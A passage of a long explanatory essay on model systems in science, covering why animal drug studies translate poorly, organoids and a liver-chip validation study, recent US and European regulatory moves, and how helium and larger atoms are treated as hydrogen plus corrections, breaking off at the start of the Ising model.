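The developers of the stroke drug NXY-059 followed much of the stroke field's checklist for animal testing, and a first large trial in 2006 found a small reduction in disability. A second trial, with more than 3,000 patients, found no benefit. Malcolm Macleod and colleagues later reviewed the animal experiments and found smaller effects in those that had assigned animals at random and kept the assessors unaware of the treatment. Ineichen and colleagues describe the same decline across the field. In a review of 37 stroke treatments, the benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials, and again from early trials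 to large ones.

### Weighing the explanations

Sueur surveyed how researchers responded to the 5% figure. He found 86 separate works that cited it by June 2026 and sorted them by their position on animal research. Ten defended animal research, 12 criticised it and 22 developed or promoted alternatives. The largest group, 39, took neither side, and most of these mentioned the figure only as background. Sueur argues for replacing animals and did all the sorting himself, so the totals are only a rough guide. According to him, each of the ten defences was limited to a particular field or purpose and accepted that translation is often poor, so the main dispute is over the cause.

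Poor design is the most hopeful explanation, because researchers could correct it. An experiment without random assignment and blind assessment may lack internal validity, meaning that it doesn't show the treatment worked even in the animals tested. A sound experiment can still lack external validity if its conditions don't match those in the clinic. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after an average of about 9.5 minutes, and patients after about 19.4. Stroke researchers often used young, healthy animals, while most patients are old and have other illnesses.

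Better technique cannot remove a real difference between species. The mouse form of the cystic fibrosis channel does not respond to ivacaftor as the human form does. A more alarming case is TGN1412, an antibody that activates CD28, the protein that gives T cells their second signal. Ehret, Torelli and colleagues (2017), in *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, explain that researchers expected it to calm the immune system, because in mice it mainly increased the T cells that restrain the others. In the first human trial, in 2006, all six volunteers needed hospital treatment after a massive release of inflammatory signals, and multiple organs malfunctioned in at least four of them.

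Tests in monkeys had not predicted the reaction either. Researchers later learned that the T cells responsible, a type of memory cell, carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys used for the tests. The laboratory mice had few memory cells of this kind because they lived in such clean conditions, and animals with more exposure to microbes did react badly. The monkey tests failed because of the animals' biology, while the mouse tests failed at least partly because of how people kept the mice. The usual division between species differences and experimental design does not separate such cases well.

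Treatments can also fail for reasons unrelated to the animal work. A company may run out of money or find a drug too hard to manufacture, and there is little incentive to seek a new approval for a cheap old drug. Human trials can be too small, or measure an outcome that misses the benefit. These reasons are most plausible for the half of treatments that never reached a human study. They are less plausible for progesterone, which had two large trials. Sueur is also right that a drug that proves ineffective or toxic in people counts as a failure of translation, whatever else went wrong.

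### What happens when animal studies improve

Sueur cites two findings that might help to choose between these explanations. MacLellan and Lalu found that animal studies designed to be closer to clinical conditions show smaller effects, and Rotter and colleagues report the same for experiments repeated across several laboratories. Sueur takes this as evidence against blaming poor design, because if bad experiments were the main problem, better ones should translate better, but instead their effects are smaller.

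But the design explanation predicts that effects will shrink when researchers remove bias, because it holds that bias inflates them. The smaller effects don't necessarily predict results in people any better, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose researchers test 100 treatments in mice. Ten of them truly work, and five of those ten would also work in people. Assume none of the other 90 would. Sloppy experiments detect eight of the ten but also give false positives for 30% of the other 90, or 27 treatments. On average, four of the 35 positives, or about 11%, will work in people. Rigorous experiments that still detect eight but cut the false positive rate to 5% give 4.5 false positives on average. There are then fewer positive results and their average effect is smaller, but 32% of them will work in people.

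In this example, better design nearly triples the success rate, but even perfect experiments could not raise it above 50%, because half of the treatments that work in mice do not work in people. Effects could shrink whether the gap between species is large or small. To find out which it is, researchers would have to compare the success rates in patients of treatments that passed rigorous animal tests and treatments that passed weak ones.

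It is probably too early to tell on a large scale whether more rigorous animal studies lead to fewer drug failures. Entwistle and colleagues cite a Danish survey in which the share of animal studies reporting random assignment rose from 24% in 2009 to 41% in 2018, and they see no sign that drug failure rates have fallen. But most animal studies were still not rigorous in 2018, and the treatments that Ineichen and colleagues followed to approval took a median of ten years from the first animal study.

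On the evidence so far, poor study design explains most of the misleading results in ALS mice and some of those in stroke. Species differences explain cases such as ivacaftor, where researchers have found the step that differs. Nobody has established why many other treatments, including progesterone, failed.

### The case for animal experiments

The best argument for animal experiments is that the 5% success rate doesn't show how many treatments would have succeeded without them. It would be a fiftyfold improvement if only one in 1,000 candidate treatments succeeded without animal testing, but no improvement if one in 20 would have succeeded anyway. The 5% also doesn't count the dangerous or useless compounds that researchers dropped because of animal results, or the good ones they dropped, which nearly included compactin. Ineichen and colleagues suggest a comparison with medical devices,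 which mostly reach the market without animal studies and might have a similarly low success rate.

Animals can also be useful without predicting whether a particular treatment will work. Allison's experiments in mice poorly predicted how many patients ipilimumab would help, but the drug might not exist without those experiments. An approval rate for individual treatments barely reflects such discoveries.

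The defenders in Sueur's survey add that some illnesses involve several organs at once. Fraser and colleagues make this argument about critical illness, and Poppelaars and colleagues make it about the complement system, a set of blood proteins that helps fight infection. Borgland argues that the brain circuits behind mental illness are still best studied in animals, even when the size of an effect does not carry over to people. Kent Lloyd wants more rigorous animal studies alongside human methods, arguing that researchers have not yet validated alternatives for every purpose. Sueur grants that whole animals still have some value for studying illnesses that involve several organs, but expects that value to shrink as human cell cultures and other substitutes improve.

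## Organoids, organ chips and the turn to human-relevant systems

In cultured cells, ivacaftor opened the human version of the cystic fibrosis channel but not the mouse version. Researchers can avoid such species differences by experimenting on human tissue. Since about 2010, they have learned to make tissue that behaves much more like an organ than a flat layer of cells does. Regulators count these systems among the new approach methodologies (NAMs), which also include computer models and chemical tests. Most NAMs use no animals, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts tests on zebrafish and on the worm *C. elegans*.

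Organoids avoid the species differences of animal models because they are human tissue, but they lack the rest of the body. Which is the better stand-in for a human depends largely on whether the effect being studied arises within one tissue or needs several.

### Growing an organoid

An organoid is a clump of tissue, usually no more than a few millimetres across, that grows from stem cells and arranges itself into something like a miniature organ. To make one, biologists can take ordinary cells from a person's skin or blood and switch on a few genes that are active in the early embryo. This turns the cells into pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any cell type. The biologists then add signalling proteins in roughly the order an embryo would produce them. Some of these proteins, such as Wnt, belong to pathways that the fly screens helped to uncover. The cells grow in a gel that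 replaces the material normally surrounding them, and over several weeks they divide, specialise and sort themselves into layers.

Organoids can be grown more quickly from stem cells taken from an adult organ. In 2013 Johanna Dekkers, Jeffrey Beekman and colleagues in the Netherlands described a test for cystic fibrosis that uses organoids grown from a small sample of a patient's rectum. In a healthy organoid, a chemical called forskolin opens the CFTR channel, and the organoid swells as fluid flows into its hollow middle. Organoids from most patients barely swell unless a drug restores the channel. Doctors can therefore test a drug on a patient's tissue before giving it to the patient, which is especially useful when the patient's mutation is too rare for a clinical trial.

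Organoids usually have no working blood vessels, and oxygen can diffuse only a few tenths of a millimetre into tissue, so the middle of a large organoid tends to die. Organoids also lack immune cells unless someone adds them, and they receive no hormones or nerve signals from other organs. Reprogramming removes most of the marks of age from a cell, and organoids made from pluripotent cells resemble fetal tissue more than adult tissue, which is a serious drawback for studying stroke or dementia.

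Organoids also vary from batch to batch. Applied Radiology's *NIH Launches $87 Million Standardized Organoid Modeling Center to Transform Biomedical Research* (2025) describes a US centre set up to make them reproducible, much as Calvin Bridges did for the fly.

### Building a liver on a chip

In an organ chip, engineers place the cells themselves. The liver chip made by the company Emulate is a small piece of clear, flexible polymer with two narrow channels, one above the other, separated by a porous membrane. Hepatocytes, the cells that do most of the liver's chemical work, sit between layers of gel in the upper channel. The lower channel holds cells that line the liver's blood vessels, along with the liver's resident immune cells and stellate cells, which can form scar tissue. Liquid flows through both channels at about 30 microlitres an hour, bringing in nutrients and any drug under test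 and carrying away what the cells release so researchers can measure it.

The flow partly replaces a blood supply, but the chip receives no immune cells from elsewhere in the body and has no heart or kidney that the drug could damage.

Researchers can also build chips from animal cells. The Wyss Institute's *Liver-Chip identifies distinct drug toxicities in human, rat, and dog models* reports that chips from the three species reproduced differences in how their livers respond to the same drugs. Animal chips help researchers check the method because they can compare a rat chip with live rats much more freely than a human chip with people. If the rat chip is accurate, there is some reason to trust the human one.

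### Twenty-seven drugs

*Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of the liver chip, which used 870 chips to test 27 drugs for drug-induced liver injury. The drugs' effects on patients' livers were already known.

Ewart and colleagues took most of their drugs from criteria that a consortium of drug companies had published for liver models. Under these criteria, a good model should distinguish seven harmful drugs from seven chemically similar ones that are safe or less harmful, and then detect six more harmful drugs. They tested the seven pairs and five more drugs, including a substitute for one they could not buy. They left out pemoline because it seems to injure the liver through an immune reaction, which the chip might not have the cells to reproduce. They added eight drugs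 that had injured patients' livers despite going through animal tests.

The researchers exposed chips to each drug for a week, at concentrations set relative to the drug's peak level in patients' blood. They measured albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make, and ALT, an enzyme that doctors use as a sign of liver damage. They also scored visible damage under a microscope. The people who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which. To classify a drug, the team divided the lowest concentration that did harm by the peak concentration in patients, and called the drug toxic if the ratio fell below a cut-off.

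In all seven pairs, the more harmful drug did damage at a lower multiple of the patient's dose. One of these drugs, the antibiotic trovafloxacin, injures animals' livers only if researchers also give the animals something that causes inflammation, but it damaged the human chips on its own.

The test flagged 87% of the harmful drugs (its sensitivity) and cleared 100% of the safe ones (its specificity). These results were compared with those from earlier studies of spheroids, simple balls of human liver cells that companies already use.

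| Test | Harmful drugs flagged | Safe drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, one donor's cells, 27 drugs | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
| Chip, two donors' cells, 18 drugs | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
| Spheroids, 22 drugs | 9 of 19 (47%) | 3 of 3 |

### How much the liver chip proved

The paper's abstract reports the 87% for all 27 drugs, but it comes from the 18 that the team tested on two donors' cells. The team also chose the cut-off after seeing the results, to detect as many harmful drugs as possible without a false positive. With a cut-off from earlier work on spheroids, and without correcting for how much of each drug binds to blood proteins, the chip detected 12 of the 15 harmful drugs, or 80%. The 87% has a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 96%.

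The specificity is much less certain, because it rests on three safe drugs. The consortium had listed pioglitazone as the safer member of a pair, but Ewart and colleagues followed a published severity scale and counted it as harmful when they calculated sensitivity. The chip flagged it. If pioglitazone and levofloxacin, another of the safer partners, had kept their original labels, the chip would have cleared four of five safe drugs.

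This matters because of what a company would do with the result. Ewart and colleagues write that a toxic signal in the chip would indicate a roughly 87% probability of harm in people. But 87% is the chance that the chip flags a drug, given that the drug is harmful. A company needs to know the chance that a drug is harmful, given that the chip flags it, which is

sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of candidate drugs that are harmful. Suppose that p is 10%. If the specificity really is 100%, every drug that the chip flags is harmful. If it is 90%, only 49% of them are, and the company would discard about as many good drugs as bad ones. A chip with 90% specificity would still clear three safe drugs out of three about 73% of the time, so the study can't tell these two cases apart.

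The comparison with animals is also indirect, because Ewart and colleagues ran no animal tests. They point out that all the harmful drugs had reached people despite animal testing, so animal tests were bound to do badly on this set. The chip's results on these drugs are good evidence that it can add something to animal tests. To show that it can replace them, researchers would also need to test it on drugs that animal tests correctly identify as harmful. Companies usually stop developing those drugs before anyone takes them, so their effects in people are often unknown.

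Emulate conducted the study itself, as the trade magazine GEN reported. The study's co-authors included scientists at two drug companies, and two outside toxicologists verified the data. The blinding and the consortium's list also offered some protection against bias, but neither constrained the choice of cut-off.

Researchers have since started to fill some of the gaps. In 2025 a team from Cincinnati Children's Hospital and Roche grew liver organoids together with T cells from the same donors and reproduced an immune reaction to the antibiotic flucloxacillin that occurs in people with a particular gene variant. Ewart and colleagues had left out pemoline because of this kind of injury. The new result shows that such reactions can be modeled, but a test of one drug provides little evidence of accuracy across many drugs.

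### Trust for a stated use

Human cells can mislead too. Tests on human blood cells gave no warning before the disastrous 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412. Richard Stebbings and colleagues later found that the tests had presented the antibody to the cells in the wrong way. Adding it to the liquid around the cells had little effect, but when it was fixed to a surface, the cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals.

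So regulators ask for evidence about a particular test for a particular purpose. In March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance with four principles for validating a NAM. Developers should define the method's context of use, meaning the regulatory question it helps answer. They should show that it is relevant to human biology and gives reliable, reproducible results. The method should also be fit for purpose, meaning that it helps the agency make a decision. RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* quotes an example from the guidance, a cell test that explains a toxic effect which animals cannot reproduce because of species differences.

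Under this approach, the liver chip could be accepted as an extra check for liver injury from small-molecule drugs, but not for antibodies, which Ewart and colleagues did not test, or for harm to other organs. By their figures, liver injury accounts for 13% of the clinical trial failures that are due to safety problems, so even a perfect liver test would not prevent most of those failures. The FDA can also formally qualify a tool, which lets companies rely on it for a stated purpose without justifying it again each time. The liver chip had not yet received this qualification in October 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

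The campaign group Rise for Animals objects in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026) that new methods must pass validation that animal tests never had to pass. This is a fair complaint about how animal tests became the default. The defence is that regulators have decades of paired results from animals and people, which give them some idea of how far to trust a finding in dogs or rats. But that record includes many failures. It would be more consistent to apply the four principles to animals as well, and a mouse given endotoxin would probably have trouble meeting them as a general model of human sepsis.

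### New rules in the United States

In December 2022, Congress changed the law to ask for "nonclinical tests" instead of animal tests before a drug's first trial in people. Nonclinical tests may or may not involve animals. The FDA's regulations, which companies and reviewers use day to day, still referred to animal studies.

In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. These are a sensible place to begin because many are designed to bind to a human protein and may act differently, or not at all, in another species. They are also expensive to test. Nexithon Technologies cites FDA figures of 144 non-human primates for a typical antibody, at up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on using fewer primates to test certain antibodies.

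On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a direct final rule, a procedure agencies use for changes they expect to be uncontroversial. The rule replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" throughout the affected regulations. It does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The agency also opened a database of 25 examples, drawn from its public review documents, of how developers have used NAMs.

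According to Rise for Animals, the rule will take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, and the public can comment until 7 December 2026. If the FDA receives significant objections, it will withdraw the rule and go through the slower ordinary process. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would require the agency to make the change anyway. The Senate passed its version of the bill in December 2025 and the House passed its own in July 2026, but by late September the two chambers had not agreed on a single text.

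On the same day as the rule, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), which funds much of the country's medical research, announced $88 million for ten building projects under a programme that used to pay largely for animal research facilities. It is also offering more than $7 million in prizes for better sensors and setting up a laboratory where robots and AI will run experiments on standardised organoids. In March, the agency had already announced more than $150 million for non-animal methods (Amundson and Block, 2026).

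It will be hard to tell whether any of this reduces the number of animals used in research. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* (2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive public count. Institutions with NIH funding report an average daily inventory about every four years, and may count either animals or cages. NIH has asked them whether an annual count would be feasible.

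### British and European plans

The UK government's strategy, published in November 2025, aimed to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to reduce the use of dogs and monkeys in studies of how drugs move through the body by 2030. This order makes scientific sense because irritation is mostly a local effect in tissue that laboratories can grow, whereas a drug's movement through the body depends on the gut, liver, kidneys and blood together.

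The European Union completed its ban on animal testing for cosmetics in 2013. Ten years later the European Commission promised a roadmap for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety assessment. Differences between countries' rules matter to drug companies, which usually want one set of studies that every regulator will accept. If the regulator in one large market still expects a monkey study, a company may have to run it regardless of what the FDA allows. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* lists international harmonisation among the problems that remained a year after the US roadmap.

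### When the body matters

Compactin, the first statin, is a good argument for keeping some animal studies, because a dish of cells has no blood cholesterol to lower. The drug did not lower cholesterol in rats, but it did in dogs and monkeys. Ipilimumab is a similar case, since it acts on T cells and would have shown no effect in a tumour organoid without them. Researchers could now add T cells to the organoid, but only because they already know that T cells matter, whereas an animal also contains parts whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

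Other effects are hard even to define in a dish, such as changes in behaviour, or how the heart, kidneys and blood vessels together control blood pressure. Sueur, who wants to replace animals, also sees particular value in pets that develop diseases naturally. Dogs spontaneously develop kinds of tumour that laboratory rodents seldom get, and a veterinary trial may help the dogs that take part. He adds that engineers are building immune cells into organ chips, which weakens one of the usual arguments for using animals.

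Researchers can also combine organoids with live animals. Rise for Animals describes a Stanford study, published in September 2026, in which researchers bred mice without most of the cerebral cortex and implanted human brain organoids in the empty space. Three months later, human tissue made up more than 90% of the cortex by volume in the surviving animals. The researchers could then study human brain tissue in an animal that moves and learns, and in one experiment they restricted the animals' oxygen to imitate a brain injury. Rise for Animals objects that a technology meant to replace animals had become the basis of a new animal model. The researchers still needed a mouse because an organoid has no body of its own.

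## The hydrogen atom as a starting point for larger atoms

Nobody can list everything an organoid lacks, but physicists can write down the forces that act in larger atoms and not in hydrogen, which has only one electron, so they can treat larger atoms as hydrogen plus corrections. This method works only if the solution for hydrogen comes from the right theory. Bohr's model, the first theory to predict hydrogen's energies correctly, was wrong about how the electron behaves.

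### Bohr's success and the failure on helium

In 1913 Niels Bohr pictured the electron circling the nucleus as a planet circles the sun. He allowed only orbits in which the angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) is a whole-number multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. The possible energies are then

E = −13.6 eV × Z²/n²

Z is the charge of the nucleus (1 for hydrogen, 2 for helium), and n = 1, 2, 3 and so on numbers the levels from the lowest up. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The minus sign means that the electron is bound, so it takes 13.6 eV to pull hydrogen's electron out of the lowest level. An electron that drops to a lower level emits light carrying the difference in energy, which explained the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. For a helium atom that has lost one electron, the formula gives 54.4 eV for removing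 the other, which agrees with measurement.

Other parts of the model were wrong. Bucher (2008), in *Rise and premature fall of the old quantum theory*, points out that it gives the wrong angular momentum and makes the atom a flat ring instead of a sphere. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and relativity and derived a formula for tiny splittings in hydrogen's spectral lines, which experiments confirmed very precisely. Paul Dirac's theory of 1928 gave the same energies for different reasons, including the electron's spin, which was unknown in 1916. So the formula's excellent agreement with experiments on hydrogen did not show that Sommerfeld's theory was right.

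The problem with extending the hydrogen model to larger atoms appeared with helium. In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, Bohr (1913) put helium's two electrons on opposite sides of a single circular orbit. The nucleus attracts each electron with two units of charge, and repulsion from the other electron, twice as far away, cancels a quarter of a unit. The total binding energy is then 2 × 1.75² = 6.125 times hydrogen's, or 83.3 eV, compared with a measured value of about 79.0 eV. That is only 5% too high, but the model also gives 28.9 eV for the energy needed to remove one electron, and the correct value is 24.6 eV.

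More elaborate orbits did not make the predictions for helium more accurate. Gimeno and Xipell (2025), in *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*, describe several attempts, including one in 1922 by John Van Vleck, who put the electrons on two circles tilted relative to each other. His laborious calculation gave 20.7 eV for removing one electron, when the accepted measurement was 25.4 eV. According to *Coulomb oscillations as a remedy for the helium atom* (2007), the most elaborate models missed the total energy by about 5%, as Bohr's had, but in the opposite direction.

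In 1922 Werner Heisenberg nearly matched the measured value by allowing half-integer quantum numbers, but he did not publish the result after Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli objected. Esposito and Naddeo (2012), in *Majorana solutions to the two-electron problem*, call this success accidental because similar methods failed for helium's excited states. Max Born and Heisenberg studied those states systematically in 1923 and concluded that either the quantum rules were wrong or electrons did not obey ordinary mechanics.

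### What Schrödinger's equation added

In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger replaced the orbit with a wavefunction, ψ, whose squared size gives the probability of finding the electron at each place. For one electron the equation is

−½∇²ψ − (Z/r)ψ = Eψ

in units where energy 1 is 27.2 eV. The first term is the energy of motion, which is larger when the wavefunction curves more sharply. The second is the attraction of the nucleus at distance r. Because the attraction depends on distance and not on direction, the equation splits into separate equations for the distance and the angles, and mathematicians already knew how to solve these. (The nucleus moves slightly too, but a small adjustment to the electron's mass takes care of that.) Solutions that fade away far from the nucleus exist only at Bohr's energies. Each one is called an orbital, and its name combines n with a letter for its shape, so 1s is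 the lowest and is spherical.

For helium the equation is

−½∇₁²ψ − ½∇₂²ψ − (2/r₁)ψ − (2/r₂)ψ + (1/r₁₂)ψ = Eψ

where r₁ and r₂ are the electrons' distances from the nucleus and r₁₂ is the distance between them. The last term, their repulsion, depends on both positions at once, so the equation no longer splits, and nobody has found an exact formula for the solution.

The Schrödinger equation gave physicists much less freedom to adjust their models than the old theory had. Under the old theory, Van Vleck and his colleagues could always try another arrangement of orbits when one failed. The charges and masses of helium's particles determine its Schrödinger equation, so a wrong answer from a good calculation would have counted against the theory itself.

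### Helium, one correction at a time

The University of Texas' *Helium Atom* works through the first steps. If the electrons did not repel each other, each would have the energy of a single electron around a nucleus with charge 2. The total would be

2 × (−13.6 × 2²) = −108.8 eV

which is almost 40% too low.

The next step keeps the same two wavefunctions and adds the average repulsion between the electrons, treating each as a fixed cloud of charge. This repulsion adds (5/4) × Z × 13.6 eV, or 34 eV, and raises the total energy to −74.8 eV.

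But repulsion also makes the clouds spread out. To allow for this, replace the charge of 2 in the wavefunctions with an adjustable number α. In units of 13.6 eV, the energy is

E(α) = 2α² − 8α + (5/4)α

The terms are the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nucleus and their repulsion from each other. The energy is lowest, at −77.5 eV, when α = 27/16, or about 1.69. This α is the effective nuclear charge, which is less than the actual charge of 2 because each electron partly shields the other from the nucleus, an effect physicists call screening.

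The variational principle justifies choosing the lowest energy. Any trial wavefunction is a mixture of the atom's true states, so its average energy cannot be below that of the lowest state. The −74.8 eV is therefore an upper bound. Tel Aviv University's *QC Class17* notes that −108.8 eV is a lower bound, since it leaves out a term that is always positive. The true energy can thus be placed between these two values without measuring it.

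The University of Michigan's *The Helium Atom* lists the results of further refinements, given here in electronvolts.

| Wavefunction | Energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| Repulsion ignored | −108.8 |
| Average repulsion, charge 2 | −74.8 |
| Average repulsion, charge 27/16 | −77.5 |
| Best possible separate function for each electron | −77.9 |
| Adjusted charge, with a simple factor for r₁₂ | −78.7 |
| Hylleraas (1929), ten adjustable numbers | −79.0 |
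| Measured | −79.0 |

In 1926 Albrecht Unsöld made the first calculation of this kind. He included the average repulsion and got 20.3 eV for removing one electron from helium, slightly worse than Van Vleck's figure from the old theory. But physicists knew how to improve the new calculation, unlike the old one. Georg Kellner reached 23.75 eV by introducing the adjustable charge and adding more terms. Egil Hylleraas got 24.35 eV in 1928, but spectroscopists had measured 24.47 eV (24.59 eV with today's constants), and the gap was far larger than their measurement error. Esposito and Naddeo quote Hylleraas's later remark that the result "might as well have been taken to be a disproof".

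Hylleraas then included the distance between the electrons in the wavefunction, and by 1929 he was within a few thousandths of an electronvolt of the measured value. Blinder, in *Personal computer realizations for two classics of quantum chemistry*, describes this work as months of drudgery on hand-cranked calculating machines. The series of results was much better evidence than a single close number would have been, because each improvement moved the answer in a direction the theory required, and the series converged on the measured value.

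### When the corrections are small

Hylleraas also worked out how the corrections change with the charge of the nucleus. For any atom or ion with two electrons, the energy needed to remove one is approximately

13.6 eV × (Z² − 1.25Z + 0.315 − 0.0175/Z + 0.0055/Z²)

The first term is the hydrogen-like value, the second is the average repulsion, and the others are further adjustments. With Z = 2, this gives 24.6 eV for helium. As Z increases, the first term grows fastest, so the hydrogen-like picture becomes more accurate. Average repulsion offsets 31% of the uncorrected total energy in helium, but only 10% in a carbon atom with only two electrons left.

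The approximation is worst for a hydrogen atom with an extra electron, where Z is 1. The adjusted-charge method puts the energy needed to remove that electron at about −0.7 eV, which would make the ion unstable. The ion is in fact stable, with a measured value of 0.75 eV, and the longer formula gives +0.7 eV. The adjusted-charge method is off by 2% for helium's total energy, but it fails here because the removal energy is a small difference between two large energies.

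### Hartree's method for larger atoms

Hylleraas's approach quickly becomes impractical with more electrons. In 1927 Douglas Hartree proposed giving each electron its own orbital and replacing its repulsion from the others with an average. For helium, the potential energy of the first electron would be

V₁(r₁) = −Z/r₁ + ∫ |ψ₂(r₂)|²/r₁₂ d³r₂

where the integral adds up the repulsion from every part of the second electron's cloud. The calculation starts with a guess at all the orbitals. From these, the physicist works out the average potential for each electron, solves a one-electron equation in that potential, and gets a new set of orbitals. The physicist repeats this until the orbitals that come out match those that went in, and the result is then "self-consistent". The equations are still close relatives of hydrogen's, since each involves one electron in a roughly spherical field. (Mean-field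 theory applies the same kind of averaging to magnets.)

Hartree treated helium first, then larger atoms and ions such as sodium and rubidium. His figure of 24.85 eV for removing an electron from helium is accurate because two errors partly cancelled. He calculated it as if the remaining electron stayed as it was, when in fact it settles closer to the nucleus. Correcting for this lowers the method's result to about 23.4 eV. The method was more reliable for the distribution of charge. Hans Bethe found that Hartree's distribution agreed very well with Hylleraas's.

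### What a single electron cannot show

Hartree's average leaves out correlation, the tendency of electrons to avoid each other from moment to moment. If one electron is on the left of the nucleus, the other is somewhat more likely to be on the right. No choice of separate orbitals can represent this. In helium, the resulting error is 1.1 eV, or 1.4% of the total energy. Chemists can't ignore an error of this size, because it is about a quarter of the energy that holds a hydrogen molecule together. Multiplying the wavefunction by 1 + c·r₁₂, where r₁₂ is the distance between the electrons and c is a suitable number, makes it larger when the electrons are far apart and removes most of the error.

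Exchange is stranger. Electrons are identical, and the full wavefunction, including their spins, must change sign if two of them swap places. Suppose one of helium's electrons is in the 1s orbital and the other in 2s. If their spins are parallel, the part of the wavefunction that depends on position has to supply the change of sign, so it is zero wherever the electrons would coincide. If the spins are opposed, it is not. The electrons are therefore farther apart on average when their spins are parallel, and the energy is lower. The two energies are

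E = I(1s) + I(2s) + J ± K

Here I is the energy of each electron alone with the nucleus, J is the ordinary repulsion between the two clouds, and K is the exchange energy, which takes the minus sign when the spins are parallel. The measured gap is about 0.8 eV. Heisenberg used this idea in 1926 to explain why helium has two separate sets of spectral lines, which no one had been able to explain with the old theory. Vladimir Fock later added exchange to Hartree's method.

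The same rule about swapping implies Pauli's exclusion principle, that no two electrons in an atom can share both an orbital and a spin. Without it, all 26 of iron's electrons would occupy the 1s orbital and there would be no periodic table. Hydrogen has only one electron, so nobody could have discovered the principle by studying it. Pauli proposed the principle in 1925 from evidence about atoms with many electrons, and the attractions and repulsions between particles don't imply it. Physicists therefore had to study larger atoms to learn what the corrections to the hydrogen model should include.

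### Why 4s fills before 3d

In hydrogen the energy depends only on n, so an electron in 3d, at −1.5 eV, is more tightly bound than one in 4s, at −0.85 eV. If potassium's orbitals followed the same order, its nineteenth electron would be in 3d, since the other 18 fill the orbitals up to 3p. It is in 4s instead, and potassium is a soft, reactive metal like sodium.

In potassium, a 4s electron has lower energy than a 3d electron because the other 18 electrons screen it less from the nucleus. A 3d electron stays mostly outside the cloud of these electrons, which cancels all but about one of the nucleus's 19 units of charge. A 4s electron spends part of its time inside the cloud, where the attraction is much stronger. The 3d electron has an energy of −1.7 eV, close to the hydrogen value, while the 4s electron has −4.3 eV. In hydrogen's formula, these energies correspond to effective nuclear charges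 of 1.05 and 2.26.

Scandium has a nuclear charge of 21. With two electrons removed, it has 19 electrons, like potassium, but the last one is in 3d. The stronger nucleus has restored hydrogen's order of energy levels, much as a larger Z makes the hydrogen-like picture better for two electrons.

### Why physicists can trust the corrections

Starting from hydrogen is justified because the same equation governs hydrogen and larger atoms, physicists know which terms hydrogen leaves out, and they can calculate those terms or put limits on them. The old quantum theory did not meet the first condition. Biologists rarely meet the second, and it would be hard to describe a person's immune system as a mouse's plus a list of corrections. Any network proposed as a similar starting point for deep learning would have to meet all three conditions.

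The third condition is harder to meet for larger atoms. A wavefunction for N electrons depends on 3N coordinates, so storing it at ten values of each coordinate would take a million numbers for helium and 10⁷⁸ for iron. Physicists know the exact equation but have to approximate its solutions, so they still have to check the approximations against more accurate calculations on small atoms and measurements on large ones.

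An exactly solvable system can also reveal that the equation itself is incomplete. Dirac's theory predicted that two of hydrogen's levels with n = 2 have exactly the same energy. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford used microwave techniques developed for wartime radar to show that the levels differ by about four millionths of an electronvolt. Physics Today's *Hans Bethe and quantum electrodynamics* describes this Lamb shift as the main subject of that year's Shelter Island conference of leading physicists. The shift comes from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field. *History and Some Aspects of the Lamb Shift* recounts that calculations under the rules of the time gave an infinite value for it, and physicists had to rework quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact. A discrepancy that small would have gone unnoticed in helium, where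 even Hylleraas's result was off by hundreds of times as much. Hydrogen has only one electron, so physicists could not attribute the discrepancy to an approximate treatment of the repulsion between electrons.

Helium calculations are now precise enough to raise a similar question. In *Theory for the Rydberg states of helium*, Drake and Bondy (2026) corrected their calculations for the motion and size of the nucleus, relativity and quantum electrodynamics, then combined them with 28 measured frequencies to find the energy needed to remove an electron from helium's lowest state with parallel spins. The result differs from the theoretical value for that state by about one part in 2.4 billion, nine times the estimated uncertainty. This confirms a gap that Clausen, Gamlin and colleagues (2025) had found by a different analysis in *Metrology in a two-electron atom*. Nobody has explained the gap.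 The theoretical calculation may contain a mistake, or the higher-order corrections may be larger than expected. Theorists have also considered an undiscovered low-mass particle that produces an extra force between electrons. Experiments on hydrogen could not detect this force because hydrogen has only one electron.

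## The Ising model and universal behaviour near critical points

Hydrogen is a useful starting point because physicists can add back the terms it leaves out. The Ising model, a grid of plus and minus signs, leaves out almost everything about a real magnet or fluid, yet it predicts a few properties of real fluids about as accurately as anyone can measure them.

Physicists invented the Ising model to explain magnets. In 1895 Pierre Curie found that a magnet loses its magnetisation above a certain temperature, now called the Curie temperature. He also remarked that a fluid's density responds to temperature and pressure much as a magnet's magnetisation responds to temperature and an external magnetic field (quoted in Ising, Folk and colleagues, 2017, *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model*). In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz suggested that the atoms in a crystal act as tiny magnets that can point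 in only two opposite directions. He later asked his student Ernst Ising to find out whether such atoms could make a magnet.

### A grid of plus and minus signs

Each site of a lattice, such as the crossings on a sheet of graph paper, holds a spin s that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

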